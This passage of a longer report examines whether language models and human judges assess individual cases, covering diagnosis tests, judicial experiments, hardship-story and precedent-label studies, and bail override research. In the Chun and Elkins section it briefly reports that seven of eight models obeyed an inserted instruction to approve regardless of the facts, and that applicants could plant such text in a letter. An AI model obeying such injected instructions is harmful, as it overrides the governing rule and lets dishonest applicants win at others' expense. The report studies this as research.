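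Instructions do less than one might hope, even when they list what to ignore, as they did for the triage models. Having several copies of a model debate a case did little to improve diagnosis. One such system, using Qwen3-32B, lowered the rate of keeping the old diagnosis from 43 to 40 percent but got fewer of the original cases right. Chen and colleagues suspect that the copies all lean toward the typical answer and reinforce it in debate.

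Their own system makes the model list the patient's findings, look up evidence that separates the competing diagnoses, and count expected findings that are missing. It also draws on 853 practice cases from the same source as the test. The system is built on Qwen3-32B and raised that model's accuracy on the original cases from 40 to 69 percent. It also cut the rate of keeping the old diagnosis to 34 percent. Of the 69 pairs per 100 in which it got the original right, it also got the edited case right in 24, kept the old diagnosis in 23, and switched to another wrong one in 22. That is a success rate of about 35 percent on the edited cases, compared with 29 percent for Qwen3-32B alone, so most of the gain was in ordinary diagnosis.

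*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the paired test part of the diagnosis. Several copies of a model act as specialists. Each removes or alters a finding in the case, measures how much its confidence in a diagnosis changes, and shares the result in a discussion. If confidence in a clot in the lung hardly falls when the history of clots is removed, that is a reason to examine in the discussion what the diagnosis is based on.

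You et al. tested this method with seven models on three sets of cases, and it gave each model its highest average accuracy. The gain over ordinary step-by-step prompting ranged from about 2 points for one small medical model to 13 for Llama 3.1 8B. The cases were fixed, so the gains do not show that the system would change its answer if a patient's details were edited. The method does record which findings affected the diagnosis, and a doctor could compare that record with the written explanation.

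A hospital can avoid much of the difficulty when a rule has a numerical threshold. A language model can find the creatinine clearance in the chart, and ordinary code can check whether it is below 30, just as Vera Zúñiga leaves the scoring to code. The tramadol warning would then disappear whenever the clearance is 30 or higher, provided the model copied the number correctly. The nurse's note about coughing has no such threshold, so the model still has to judge what it means for the patient.

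## Experiments that change the facts of legal cases and claims

Many facts in legal disputes have no numerical threshold either, and legal scholars tested how judges handle them before anyone tested language models. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave U.S. federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They edited the file into four versions, one for each combination of a defendant portrayed as sympathetic or unsympathetic and a precedent that supported or opposed the lower court's decision. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal, so a judge who followed only the law would react to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

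Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, report that the decisions of 31 federal judges varied strongly with sympathy but not with the precedent. Law professors had expected the precedent to have the stronger effect. When Spamann and Klöhn ran the same experiment on 91 elite American law students, their decisions varied with the precedent but not with sympathy.

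### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, the model reacted strongly to the precedent and not to the portrayal. Posner and Saran then tried to make it decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that another language model drafted and Posner and Saran edited, reports that GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

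The human side of this comparison rests on few judges. If 15 read one portrayal and 16 read the other, and opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.25/15 + 0.25/16), or about 18 percentage points. An experiment that small can detect only a very large effect, so it is weak evidence that precedent has no influence on judges. Spamann and Kloehn also call the precedent weak, so a judge who gives it little weight may be reading it correctly, and GPT-4o's strong reaction to it does not prove that the model handled the law better.

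### Which state's law applies

In a larger experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a routine question, whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident case. The accident happened in one of the two states, and both parties lived in the other. For the exercise, some judges sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened. The others sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Here that would ordinarily be the state where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

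The journal version, Klerman and Spamann (2024), reports that judges followed the law about 77 percent of the time under Wyoming's rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, add that judges who should have applied the standard tended to choose the law of the place of the accident anyway, perhaps falling back on an older and simpler rule. The experiment found no evidence that sympathy mattered, so it is hard to say that judges in general follow their sympathies while language models follow the law.

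Posner and Saran gave the same problem to newer models in a 2026 paper, *Silicon Formalism*. According to passages that readers quoted on Hacker News, OpenAI's GPT-5 made no errors and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every condition, but some other language models departed from it.

A perfect score on this problem is impressive, but the problem is narrow. Choosing between two states' laws takes a few steps once the facts are clear. One reader on Hacker News objected that judges usually leave such questions to their clerks, and another wondered whether GPT-5 had seen the original study in its training data. Posner and Saran, like Klerman and Spamann, call any departure from the law an "error," but they note that a standard gives judges discretion, so a judge who departs from its most obvious reading may be using that discretion.

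### Fidelity to law or loss of judgment

According to a Washington Post column excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the war crimes results show either the fallibility of human judges or "their superior wisdom." The argument for fallibility is that if a defendant's likable character has no legal bearing on an appeal, letting it affect the outcome treats people with identical legal claims differently. GPT-4o passed the paired test for invariance, while the judges did not.

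Posner and Saran accept that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but they doubt that this made it a better judge. Their main reason, quoted by Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge in Missouri, is that the judges' "apparent weakness" is a strength, because a judge can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result. They also point out that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as students did, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals.

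The comparison with students does not show that sympathy improved the judges' decisions, because professionals may be better judges overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. Showing an improvement would require identifying cases in which the precedent led to an unjust result and finding that the judges departed from it mostly in those cases. The experiment did not test this. It varied how likable the defendant was, and rules can treat unlikable people unjustly too.

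Posner gave a plausible explanation of the models' behavior in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Language models learn about judging from published opinions, which contain the "official story" of the law, and judges do not write in them that they felt sorry for someone. If that is right, a model's training data includes millions of pages in which judges officially ignore sympathy and few in which they admit to it.

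The correct reading depends on the governing law. Ignoring a defendant's hard childhood is proper in an appeal about a point of law, but a jury choosing between death and imprisonment has to be free to weigh it, and a model that ignored it there would make a legal error. The war crimes appeal cannot show whether GPT-4o would notice this difference. Telling the model to consider sympathy was not a fair test, because sympathy was still legally irrelevant to that appeal, as the model correctly pointed out.

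A better test would put the same defendant's life story into two case files. In the first, the defendant argues that the lower court misread a statute. In the second, the defendant has lost that argument and asks for a lighter sentence under a law that requires the court to consider personal history. The life story should affect only the second decision. If it affects both, the model is responding to personal facts even when they are legally irrelevant. If it affects neither, the model has learned to disregard personal facts even when the law makes them relevant.

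*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. Different judges giving different sentences for the same crime is a serious injustice, and a model could reduce it. But consistency doesn't show that a model assesses each defendant individually, because a printed table of sentences would be perfectly consistent while taking no account of the defendant.

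Different models can disagree even when each is consistent. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* gave five models the same facts and asked for business advice, not a court ruling, on whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity appears and the other party can be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 3.9 percent of the time. An agency that replaced fifty inconsistent officials with one consistent model would adopt that model's answers to contested questions, probably without knowing what they were.

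### Hardship stories and clear rules

People who apply for a loan or a benefit often explain their circumstances, and the explanation may be moving but irrelevant. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested whether such stories change the decisions of eight language models. They wrote nine scenarios in health care, finance and education, each with a written rule that determined the correct answer.

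In one scenario, a homeowner wants to refinance a mortgage. The rule requires a credit score of at least 680, the applicant's score is 672, and the correct decision is to refuse. The researchers made three kinds of changes:

- **Emotion:** they added a vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger.
- **Neutral text:** they added a passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden.
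- **Evidence:** they raised the credit score to 700, so that the correct decision became approval.

The neutral text separates the effect of emotion from the effect of a longer file. Chun and Elkins measured the difference in approval rates with Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates with the emotional and the neutral text. Chun and Elkins found an *h* of 0.003 for the models and put comparable effects on people between 0.3 and 0.8. If the approval rate with neutral text were 50 percent, an effect of 0.003 would raise it to 50.15 percent, and effects of 0.3 and 0.8 would raise it to about 65 and 86 percent. The figures for people come from older experiments with other tasks, including studies of jurors whom a judge had told to disregard inadmissible evidence, so the comparison suggests that the models were much less susceptible than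 people but not exactly how much less.

The instructions initially told the models that the stories were inadmissible, which might explain why the stories had so little effect. Chun and Elkins removed that instruction, and the effect was still negligible. They also moved the story into the list of case facts, labeled as the applicant's statement. Approvals then rose by 2.3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be chance. In five immigration scenarios, where the law allows more exceptions, the stories raised approvals by 0.8 points, which was statistically detectable but too small to matter much in practice.

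When the researchers inserted a direct instruction to approve regardless of the facts, seven of the eight models followed it. If applicants could slip such an instruction into a supporting letter, they could win approval dishonestly, even though an honest account of hardship had no effect.

The evidence condition also deserves more attention than the near-zero effect of emotion. The models passed 82.2 percent of the checks in which a decisive fact changed. Chun and Elkins fairly treat this as confirmation that the models were not just giving fixed answers, but the models also failed more than one check in six, even though the files were short and the rules explicit. For an applicant whose credit score had risen to 700, such a failure was a greater risk than a model being swayed by another applicant's sad story.

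Chun and Elkins wrote their stories so that nothing in them bore on the rule, and they acknowledge that real stories are less tidy. Suppose the daughter of the patient with the broken hip writes to the insurer that she can't sleep, that her mother is the bravest person she knows, and that her mother choked twice at dinner on Sunday. The choking is a case-specific fact within an emotional appeal. A model that reliably disregards emotional appeals might disregard the choking too, and their experiment could not have detected that mistake.

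### How three past decisions change a fourth

When a language model handles refunds or insurance claims, the software around it can also look up other people's similar past cases and add them to the file. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the facts of a past case from the decision recorded for it.

The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules for computer games, Apple's warranty, Allianz's travel insurance and the American tax agency's rules for waiving penalties. One of them wrote 310 requests that looked like close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without any past cases, and the team kept the 65 that the model approved in some tries and denied in others. For each of these, the same researcher wrote six near-copies with a few details changed,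 so that the policy favored approval in three and denial in three.

In one request, a customer wants a refund for a cooperative survival game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours. Steam promises refunds only for games bought within the past 14 days and played for less than 2 hours, and it reviews other requests at its discretion. The customer has an argument, because an update removed the cooperative mode advertised on the store page. The three past cases with weak facts were a request to refund in-game currency, which the policy excludes, a request from a player banned from the game, and a request made 200 days after purchase. DeepSeek refused the new refund in all six tries when these cases were each marked "DENY" and granted it in all six when they were each marked "APPROVE." In one answer, it cited the "similar past cases."

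The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates over all 65 requests. It approved 55.1 percent when it saw no past cases.

| Decision recorded on the three past cases | Past cases with facts that favor approval | Past cases with facts that favor denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 38.5 points in the left column and 44.9 in the right, an average of 41.7. The effect was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the same policies. On requests under the policies of six fictional organizations, it was 53.7 points for DeepSeek, 31.2 for Luna and 30.9 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

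The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases were shown without recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved 26.2 percentage points less often if their facts favored approval, and Luna 21.0 points less often. This is probably because the models compared the case being decided with the past ones. A customer who played for 3 hours looks like someone who broke the limit when the three past customers each played for under 2 hours.

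That comparison could be good reasoning, since lawyers often distinguish a precedent by pointing to something the earlier party had and the present one lacks. If the models were doing this well, the past cases would lower approval mainly for requests that deserve denial. Three human annotators judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The past cases lowered DeepSeek's approval by about as much on requests the annotators would approve (24.6 points) as on those they would deny (23.3 points).

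This bears directly on individualized assessment because the request's chance of approval depended on what was in three other people's files. It ranged from about 6 to 74 percent, even though the request and the policy never changed and the instructions told the model to apply the policy's criteria to the facts of the request. Even correctly decided past cases lowered the approval rate, from 55.1 percent to 44.1 percent when they were approvals and to 28.7 percent when they were denials.

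For the patient with the broken hip, the equivalent would be an insurer's system that retrieves three earlier patients whose payments stopped on the predicted day. If nobody had read their charts, those denials would reflect only the insurer's habit of following the prediction and contain no information about her need for care. They could still change the outcome of a close decision against her, and her denial would then enter the database as a precedent for the next patient.

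There is a case for letting past decisions count, because people with similar claims should get similar answers, and where a policy leaves room for discretion, earlier decisions are the best evidence of how the organization uses it. Yao and colleagues cite research by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang in which past cases guided decisions better than general rules did in most of the online communities studied. But this argument works only if the past decisions were sound. In the Steam example, the policy plainly excluded two of the three refunds recorded as approved. An employee who noticed that would report a mistake in the database instead of copying it.

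### How far the effect reaches

Yao and colleagues chose requests that were close calls for DeepSeek, and decisions on clear cases should be harder to change. On 72 other requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, changing the decisions recorded in past cases moved approval by only 4.0 points. This is weak evidence that clear cases are harder to change, because the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, and such cases have little effect even on close calls. In a direct comparison on the 65 close calls, near-copies of the request itself moved approval by 42.7 points, while near-copies of another request moved it by 9.0.

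Luna's results suggest that the effect extends beyond close calls. Without past cases, Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six tries, so those 45 were fairly settled for it. Changing the decisions on their near-copies still moved its approval rate by 27.2 points.

All three models are small, cheap versions of their makers' products, and a stronger model might check a past decision against the policy before relying on it. Letting DeepSeek reason at length before answering lowered the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points, but it also lowered average approval without past cases from 54.4 to 25.0 percent.

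An organization can reduce the damage from wrong records by having a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts before showing it. Yao and colleagues tried this with a database in which they had reversed a quarter of the decisions. When the reversed decisions were concentrated in the cases the search was most likely to find, they shifted new decisions by 40.2 points toward the errors. Rechecking cut the shift to less than 10 points, and hiding the recorded decisions cut it to 16.7. But the rechecking model also made mistakes, which influenced new decisions. The measure that the researchers had chosen in advance counts those mistakes. On that measure, the four versions of the check removed an estimated 31 to 50 percent of the shift, short of the planned 70 percent.

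Hiding the recorded decisions also leaves the facts of the past cases visible, and those facts lowered approval for deserving customers. An auditor can measure the total influence of the past cases by running each new request with and without them.

### Following the law or following a decision

Chun and Elkins found that a hardship story hardly changed models' decisions, while Yao and colleagues found that three words in a database could reverse them. The two results may be compatible, because Chun and Elkins used cases in which the rule gave a definite answer, and Yao and colleagues looked for cases in which it did not. When a rule settles a case, the other facts in the file can have little effect. These experiments don't show how a hardship story would affect a close call, which is where it is most likely to sway a human official.

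The kind of text may also matter, since a line reading "Decision: APPROVE" looks more authoritative than an applicant's plea. That possibility casts doubt on the description of GPT-4o as a formalist. GPT-4o followed a precedent in the war crimes appeal, which Posner and Saran counted as fidelity to law. DeepSeek mistakenly followed recorded decisions that contradicted the written policy. Both results could come from the same tendency to follow earlier decisions, but the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

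A tester could distinguish the two explanations by keeping an earlier decision the same and changing only its authority. In one version of the file, the decision comes from a higher court whose rulings bind the judge, and in another it comes from a clerk who overlooked an exclusion in the policy. A model that follows the law should give the two decisions very different weight, while one that imitates decisions will follow both.

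Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that models' interpretations of legal language also shifted with the format of the question and often did not match human judgments. So GPT-5's perfect record on one well-defined problem about a car accident does not mean its answers would stay consistent in a dispute over the meaning of an ambiguous insurance clause.

### What an edited file leaves out

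All of these experiments supplied facts that were already established. The Steam file states that an update removed the cooperative mode, and the instructions describe the facts as verified. An employee handling a real refund request would first have to find out whether the update did that, since the customer might be mistaken or lying. Much of a trial court's work is finding facts in this way, as when a judge hears two drivers give different accounts of an accident and has to decide whom to believe. Klerman and Spamann's judges, by contrast, received a written case with the facts already settled.

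Edited files also contain every fact that the rule requires, because the researcher puts them there, and the model only has to use them. Real files are seldom that complete. William Bolster's, for example, lacked a road test for years. None of these experiments gave a model credit for noticing that such evidence was missing and asking for it.

The human results also come from artificial conditions. The judges had less than an hour, and their decisions affected no one. Posner stressed in his lecture that in real cases, judges work within an institution, subject to higher courts and to political and social pressure. A judge who knows that an appeals court will read the decision may follow the law more closely than in an experiment.

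Yao and colleagues wrote the past cases themselves and note that nobody has yet studied cases retrieved by a working system. Retrieved cases could be less similar to the new request, which would weaken their effect. They would also come from the organization's own history, so if its staff had wrongly refused one kind of claim for years, the system would retrieve those refusals whenever someone made that kind of claim again.

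## Whether human judges and reviewers supply individual judgment

Lawmakers who distrust automated decisions often require a person to take part in them, because they assume the person will notice things the model did not account for. The best evidence on whether people do so comes from American bail hearings, where researchers can compare thousands of real decisions with those a formula would make.

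### The right to a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards are mostly elements of a hearing, and Article 22 does not specify which facts the human has to look at.

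A company could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever a score recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA bases its scores on the assumption that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics. When OQ asked what data it held on her, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

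The German court that referred the case saw a gap. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it did not decide on the loan, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how it was calculated. The European court closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a bank employee sign off on the loan decision is therefore not enough to avoid Article 22. Lower courts still have to decide what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, much as Wisconsin judges have to decide when a risk score is "determinative". The legislation may also change, since EU governments were negotiating amendments to the GDPR in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

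*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues that a demand for individualized judgment cannot justify a general right to a human decision. The demand depends on the human having evidence about the person and the machine having only statistics, but an official may rely on statistics, and a developer can give a machine evidence about the individual. This point is stronger now that language models can read whole files.

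Huq also sees no obvious objection to using population-wide evidence for predictions, and asks why it can justify seat-belt laws but not bail decisions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone in a car has to wear a seat belt, whereas a bail decision based on group differences sends some people to jail and others home. For decisions about past conduct, Huq accepts Enoch and colleagues' point that statistical evidence deters poorly, but doubts that this gives the individual a right, since deterrence is the state's interest.

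Huq would exclude machines from decisions that have an ethical component or too little data behind them. For other decisions, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least a tool that avoids flawed training data and meets the usual standards of performance. "Well-calibrated" here covers more than statistical calibration.

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) makes the best argument for human judgment. It describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with previous cases or generalizing from them, and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve that goal. On this view, a model trained on earlier cases cannot do so, however many facts it uses. Binns (2019) noted that individual justice contradicts what machine-learning researchers call individual fairness, which requires similar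 treatment for similar people. For example, a judge may give a second chance to only one of two defendants with matching records, for reasons that no list captures.

Schauer would reply that judges generalize too, from the defendants they remember. Even if Binns is right that only people can do individual justice, current judges and reviewers may not be doing it.

### Formulas that predict judges

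Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, replaced a fixed bail rule with individual hearings. Magistrates used to set bail for misdemeanors from a schedule that started at $500 and rose in steps of $500 with the charges and the defendant's record. Hearings typically lasted a minute or two. Under a 2019 settlement of a civil rights lawsuit, most people arrested for misdemeanors go home without a hearing. Six groups still go before a magistrate, including people accused of domestic violence or of a new offense while awaiting trial.

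The magistrate hears a prosecutor and a public defender, then chooses between a personal bond (a promise to return to court) and a secured bond (which requires money). The magistrate can require a secured bond only after finding clear and convincing evidence that the defendant may flee or endanger the public.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and early 2025. For each magistrate, they fitted decision trees, which are branching sets of yes-or-no questions, at most five per case, about facts such as age and earlier warrants. After setting aside about 18 percent of the cases, they found trees that matched at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. They conclude that these judges generally behave like algorithms.

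That conclusion depends heavily on which cases they left out. For each magistrate, they first collected every small tree that performed about as well as the best one, then removed each case that all of those trees got wrong. Removing the cases that no formula predicts is bound to make formulas look good. Before the removal, the best tree for the median magistrate matched 78 percent of decisions, and only 4 of the 21 magistrates had a tree that reached 85 percent. (The earlier trees also faced a stiffer penalty for size, which explains some of the difference.)

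Accuracy must also be compared with a baseline. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases, so a rule of "always refuse" would match 82.5 percent of decisions without using any facts about the defendant. The trees found a pattern beyond that. For a magistrate called Judge 4, the tree scored 93 percent when the researchers gave grants and refusals equal weight, while "always refuse" would score 50 percent on that measure.

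The cases the researchers removed are the most interesting for individualized assessment. Manchanda and colleagues read 100 of them and could explain every one. Some contained clerical errors, such as a form with two kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew about events outside the county that were missing from the database. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate granted a personal bond.

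In a third group, the magistrate relied on details of the case. Two men faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member. The magistrate gave a personal bond to the man who had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, but not to the man who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child.

The researchers call all of this noise, which is reasonable if the aim is to model a typical decision. But a magistrate who distinguishes between those two men is exercising the individual judgment that the hearing is meant to provide. The paper does not divide the 100 cases by type, so we can't tell how much of the 18 percent came from individual judgment and how much from bad paperwork.

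Even a formula that predicts a magistrate's decisions very well would not prove that the magistrate ignores individual facts. Suppose that 5 defendants in 100 have a decisive fact that the database lacks, and that one magistrate always responds to it. A formula without the fact can still match 95 percent of this magistrate's decisions, compared with 100 percent for a colleague who ignores such facts. An attentive magistrate may also consider an unusual fact and rightly find that it changes nothing. A bad fit would not prove attention either, because a magistrate who sometimes tossed a coin would also be hard to predict.

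The formulas also don't reliably show the magistrates' reasons. For Judge 1, 1,188 different decision trees fit the decisions almost equally well. For Judge 17, one tree that fit well used age, while another left out age and used a medical condition. Whether the defendant was African American ranked among the 15 most important facts in the models of 12 magistrates. That deserves investigation, but race may be a proxy for something the database does not record.

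The differences between magistrates are more troubling. The models of Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite answers for 94 percent of defendants aged 24 or younger. In pairs of similar cases, a single magistrate decided both the same way 76 percent of the time, whereas two magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. The researchers describe 55 percent as close to random guessing, but 50 percent may be the wrong benchmark. Two magistrates who each granted bonds at random to 17.5 percent of defendants would agree in 0.825² + 0.175² = 71 percent of cases. The agreement figures are hard to interpret without each magistrate's rate of granting bonds.

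The split over young defendants is easier to interpret, though the two magistrates' caseloads may have differed. If one magistrate is generally strict with young defendants and the other generally lenient, both are applying a rule about a group, and the defendant's outcome depends on which magistrate is on duty.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi 2026) reviews several earlier studies that also found that judges use fewer facts than they mention. In an experiment on bail, a two-factor rule best fit the decisions of 75.5 percent of the judges. In American trademark cases, federal courts recited tests with up to thirteen factors but appeared to use two.

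### Broken legs

When a judge does depart from a formula, the decision may or may not improve. Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a helpful departure in his 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. An equation gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90 percent estimate, even though the equation has no term for broken legs. Too few people in the data had a broken leg for the equation to capture its effect on moviegoing.

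Meehl did not think the broken-leg example vindicated experts. A broken leg is easy to verify and nearly settles the question, but most facts that lead experts to claim an exception are harder to verify and less decisive. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians free to depart from a formula introduced more errors than they corrected.

A reviewer who catches every broken leg can still make decisions less accurate by also overriding the formula on hunches. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 200 errors involve a broken leg. A reviewer overrides it in 100 cases, the 10 percent that Wisconsin's corrections department expected of its staff, and catches all 20 broken legs. The other 80 overrides are hunches, no better than picking cases at random. About 65 of them replace a right answer with a wrong one, and about 15 do the reverse. In total,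 the reviewer corrects 35 errors and introduces 65, so the number of right answers falls from 800 to 770. With these figures, about 32 hunches are enough to cancel the gain from catching every broken leg.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, cite similar findings from hiring and medicine. In one study, managers who often overrode an algorithm hired worse employees. In another, differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of doctors' departures from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat.

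### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova and colleagues measured how well bail judges use this freedom. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city handled between October 2016 and March 2020. Each defendant was recommended for release or detention based on a score with fixed inputs such as age, criminal record and charges. The judges detained 12 percent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 percent of those recommended for detention. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial, so the researchers had a clear standard for evaluating the results.

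The researchers could not simply count the mistaken overrides, because when a judge detains someone whose score favored release, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved. Released defendants with the same score are not a safe substitute, because the judge may have had a good reason for the detention that the score did not reflect. The share of judges who did worse than the score ranged from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all the detained defendants would have behaved badly or that all would have behaved well.

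Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the near-random assignment of defendants to judges. Judges on comparable shifts saw comparable defendants, but some released just over 70 percent of them and others more than 95 percent. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the people released, then fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. By this estimate, 14.7 percent of defendants would miss court or be arrested again if judges released everyone.

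Repeating the exercise for defendants below each cutoff on the score showed how much misconduct the score would have produced at any release rate. For judge *j*, the effect of discretion is

Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *Sⱼ*

where *Mⱼ* is the misconduct rate among the people whom the judge released, and *Sⱼ* is the estimated rate if the score had picked the same number of people to release. At a release rate of just over 80 percent, the score's misconduct rate was 13.8 percent. A judge with that release rate and a misconduct rate of 16 percent would therefore have done 2.2 percentage points worse than the score. Because the two release rates are equal, the measure does not penalize a judge for being lenient.

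On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent (standard error 14 points) did worse than choosing at random whom to release. The people the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, higher than the 14.7 percent estimated for releasing everybody.

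These estimates assume that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judges. A more flexible method lowered the 14.7 percent to 13.5 percent, which would make the judges look slightly worse. An arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what the defendant does.

The better judges had similar experience and political affiliations to the others, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the score about as often, and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have differed in how they used information outside the score. To check this, Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts, as Manchanda and colleagues later did in Harris County. The better judges achieved lower misconduct than the model of their decisions, which suggests that they departed from their usual pattern for good reasons.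 The other judges did worse than their model, so their departures mostly added error.

Some errors came from hearing about other people's cases. After learning that an unrelated defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, while the better judges hardly reacted. Citing a later version of the study, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances.

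Manchanda and colleagues could find the cases in which a magistrate broke the pattern, but they had no data on what defendants did after release, so they could not tell whether those departures improved the decisions.

### What each kind of study can identify

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account, a score's prediction depends on recorded facts, *X*, while a judge's prediction also depends on unrecorded facts, *U*, such as remorse, and on noise, *ε*, such as fatigue. Letting a judge override the score improves predictions if the gain from *U* exceeds the losses from *ε* and from misreading *X*. The available research designs measure different parts of this tradeoff.

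| Design | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formula fitted to a judge's decisions | How regular the decisions are, and which cases break the pattern | Whether the exceptions were right |
| Laboratory test that gives people and a score the same facts | Who predicts better from recorded facts | The value of unrecorded facts, since the test has none |
| Court records with randomly assigned judges | Whether a judge's discretion helps or harms on average | Whether a particular override was right |
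| Field trial in which judges see the score in only some cases | Whether providing a score changes decisions and errors | Why judges depart from it |

Sentencing is harder to study than bail because a sentence also serves retribution and deterrence. A judge who imprisons a low-risk offender may have predicted the risk correctly and decided on other grounds.

Results differ between courts. In New York City, a simulation suggested that an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people. But the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, found no significant difference in errors whether or not judges saw the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who saw it followed it 70 percent of the time. Another analysis by the same team found that the assessment alone would have misclassified more defendants than the judges alone did. The poor record of the mid-Atlantic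 judges therefore can't be assumed to hold for every court and every score.

### When review adds information

Some reviewers accept the score without assessing the case themselves. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of this among judges, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing score declined over time. The risk may be greater where a tool is usually right, because checking it seems pointless. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés and giving some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate in assessing applicants than those with the worse AI, apparently because they made less effort.

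Other reviewers see only the system's output. A loan officer who gets a score from SCHUFA and no other information about the applicant can only accept the score or guess. An insurance reviewer who sees a predicted stay of 17 days but not the patient's chart is in the same position. Requiring a human signature in such cases delays the decision without adding any information.

Reviewers are most clearly useful when they can check the score against another source. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her. An employee looked into the result and found it was wrong. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of a child-abuse hotline whose staff were more likely to override a score when the system had calculated it incorrectly. To make corrections like these, reviewers need access to the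 facts and time to check them, but they don't need to be unusually good judges of character.

Personal impressions are riskier, and they may help some people more than others. In Virginia, judges' departures from the score were associated with more lenient sentences for some offenders, depending on age, marital status and employment, and with longer sentences for Black offenders. Binns warned in 2022 of this kind of inequity, in which human judgment softens the rule for some people but not others.

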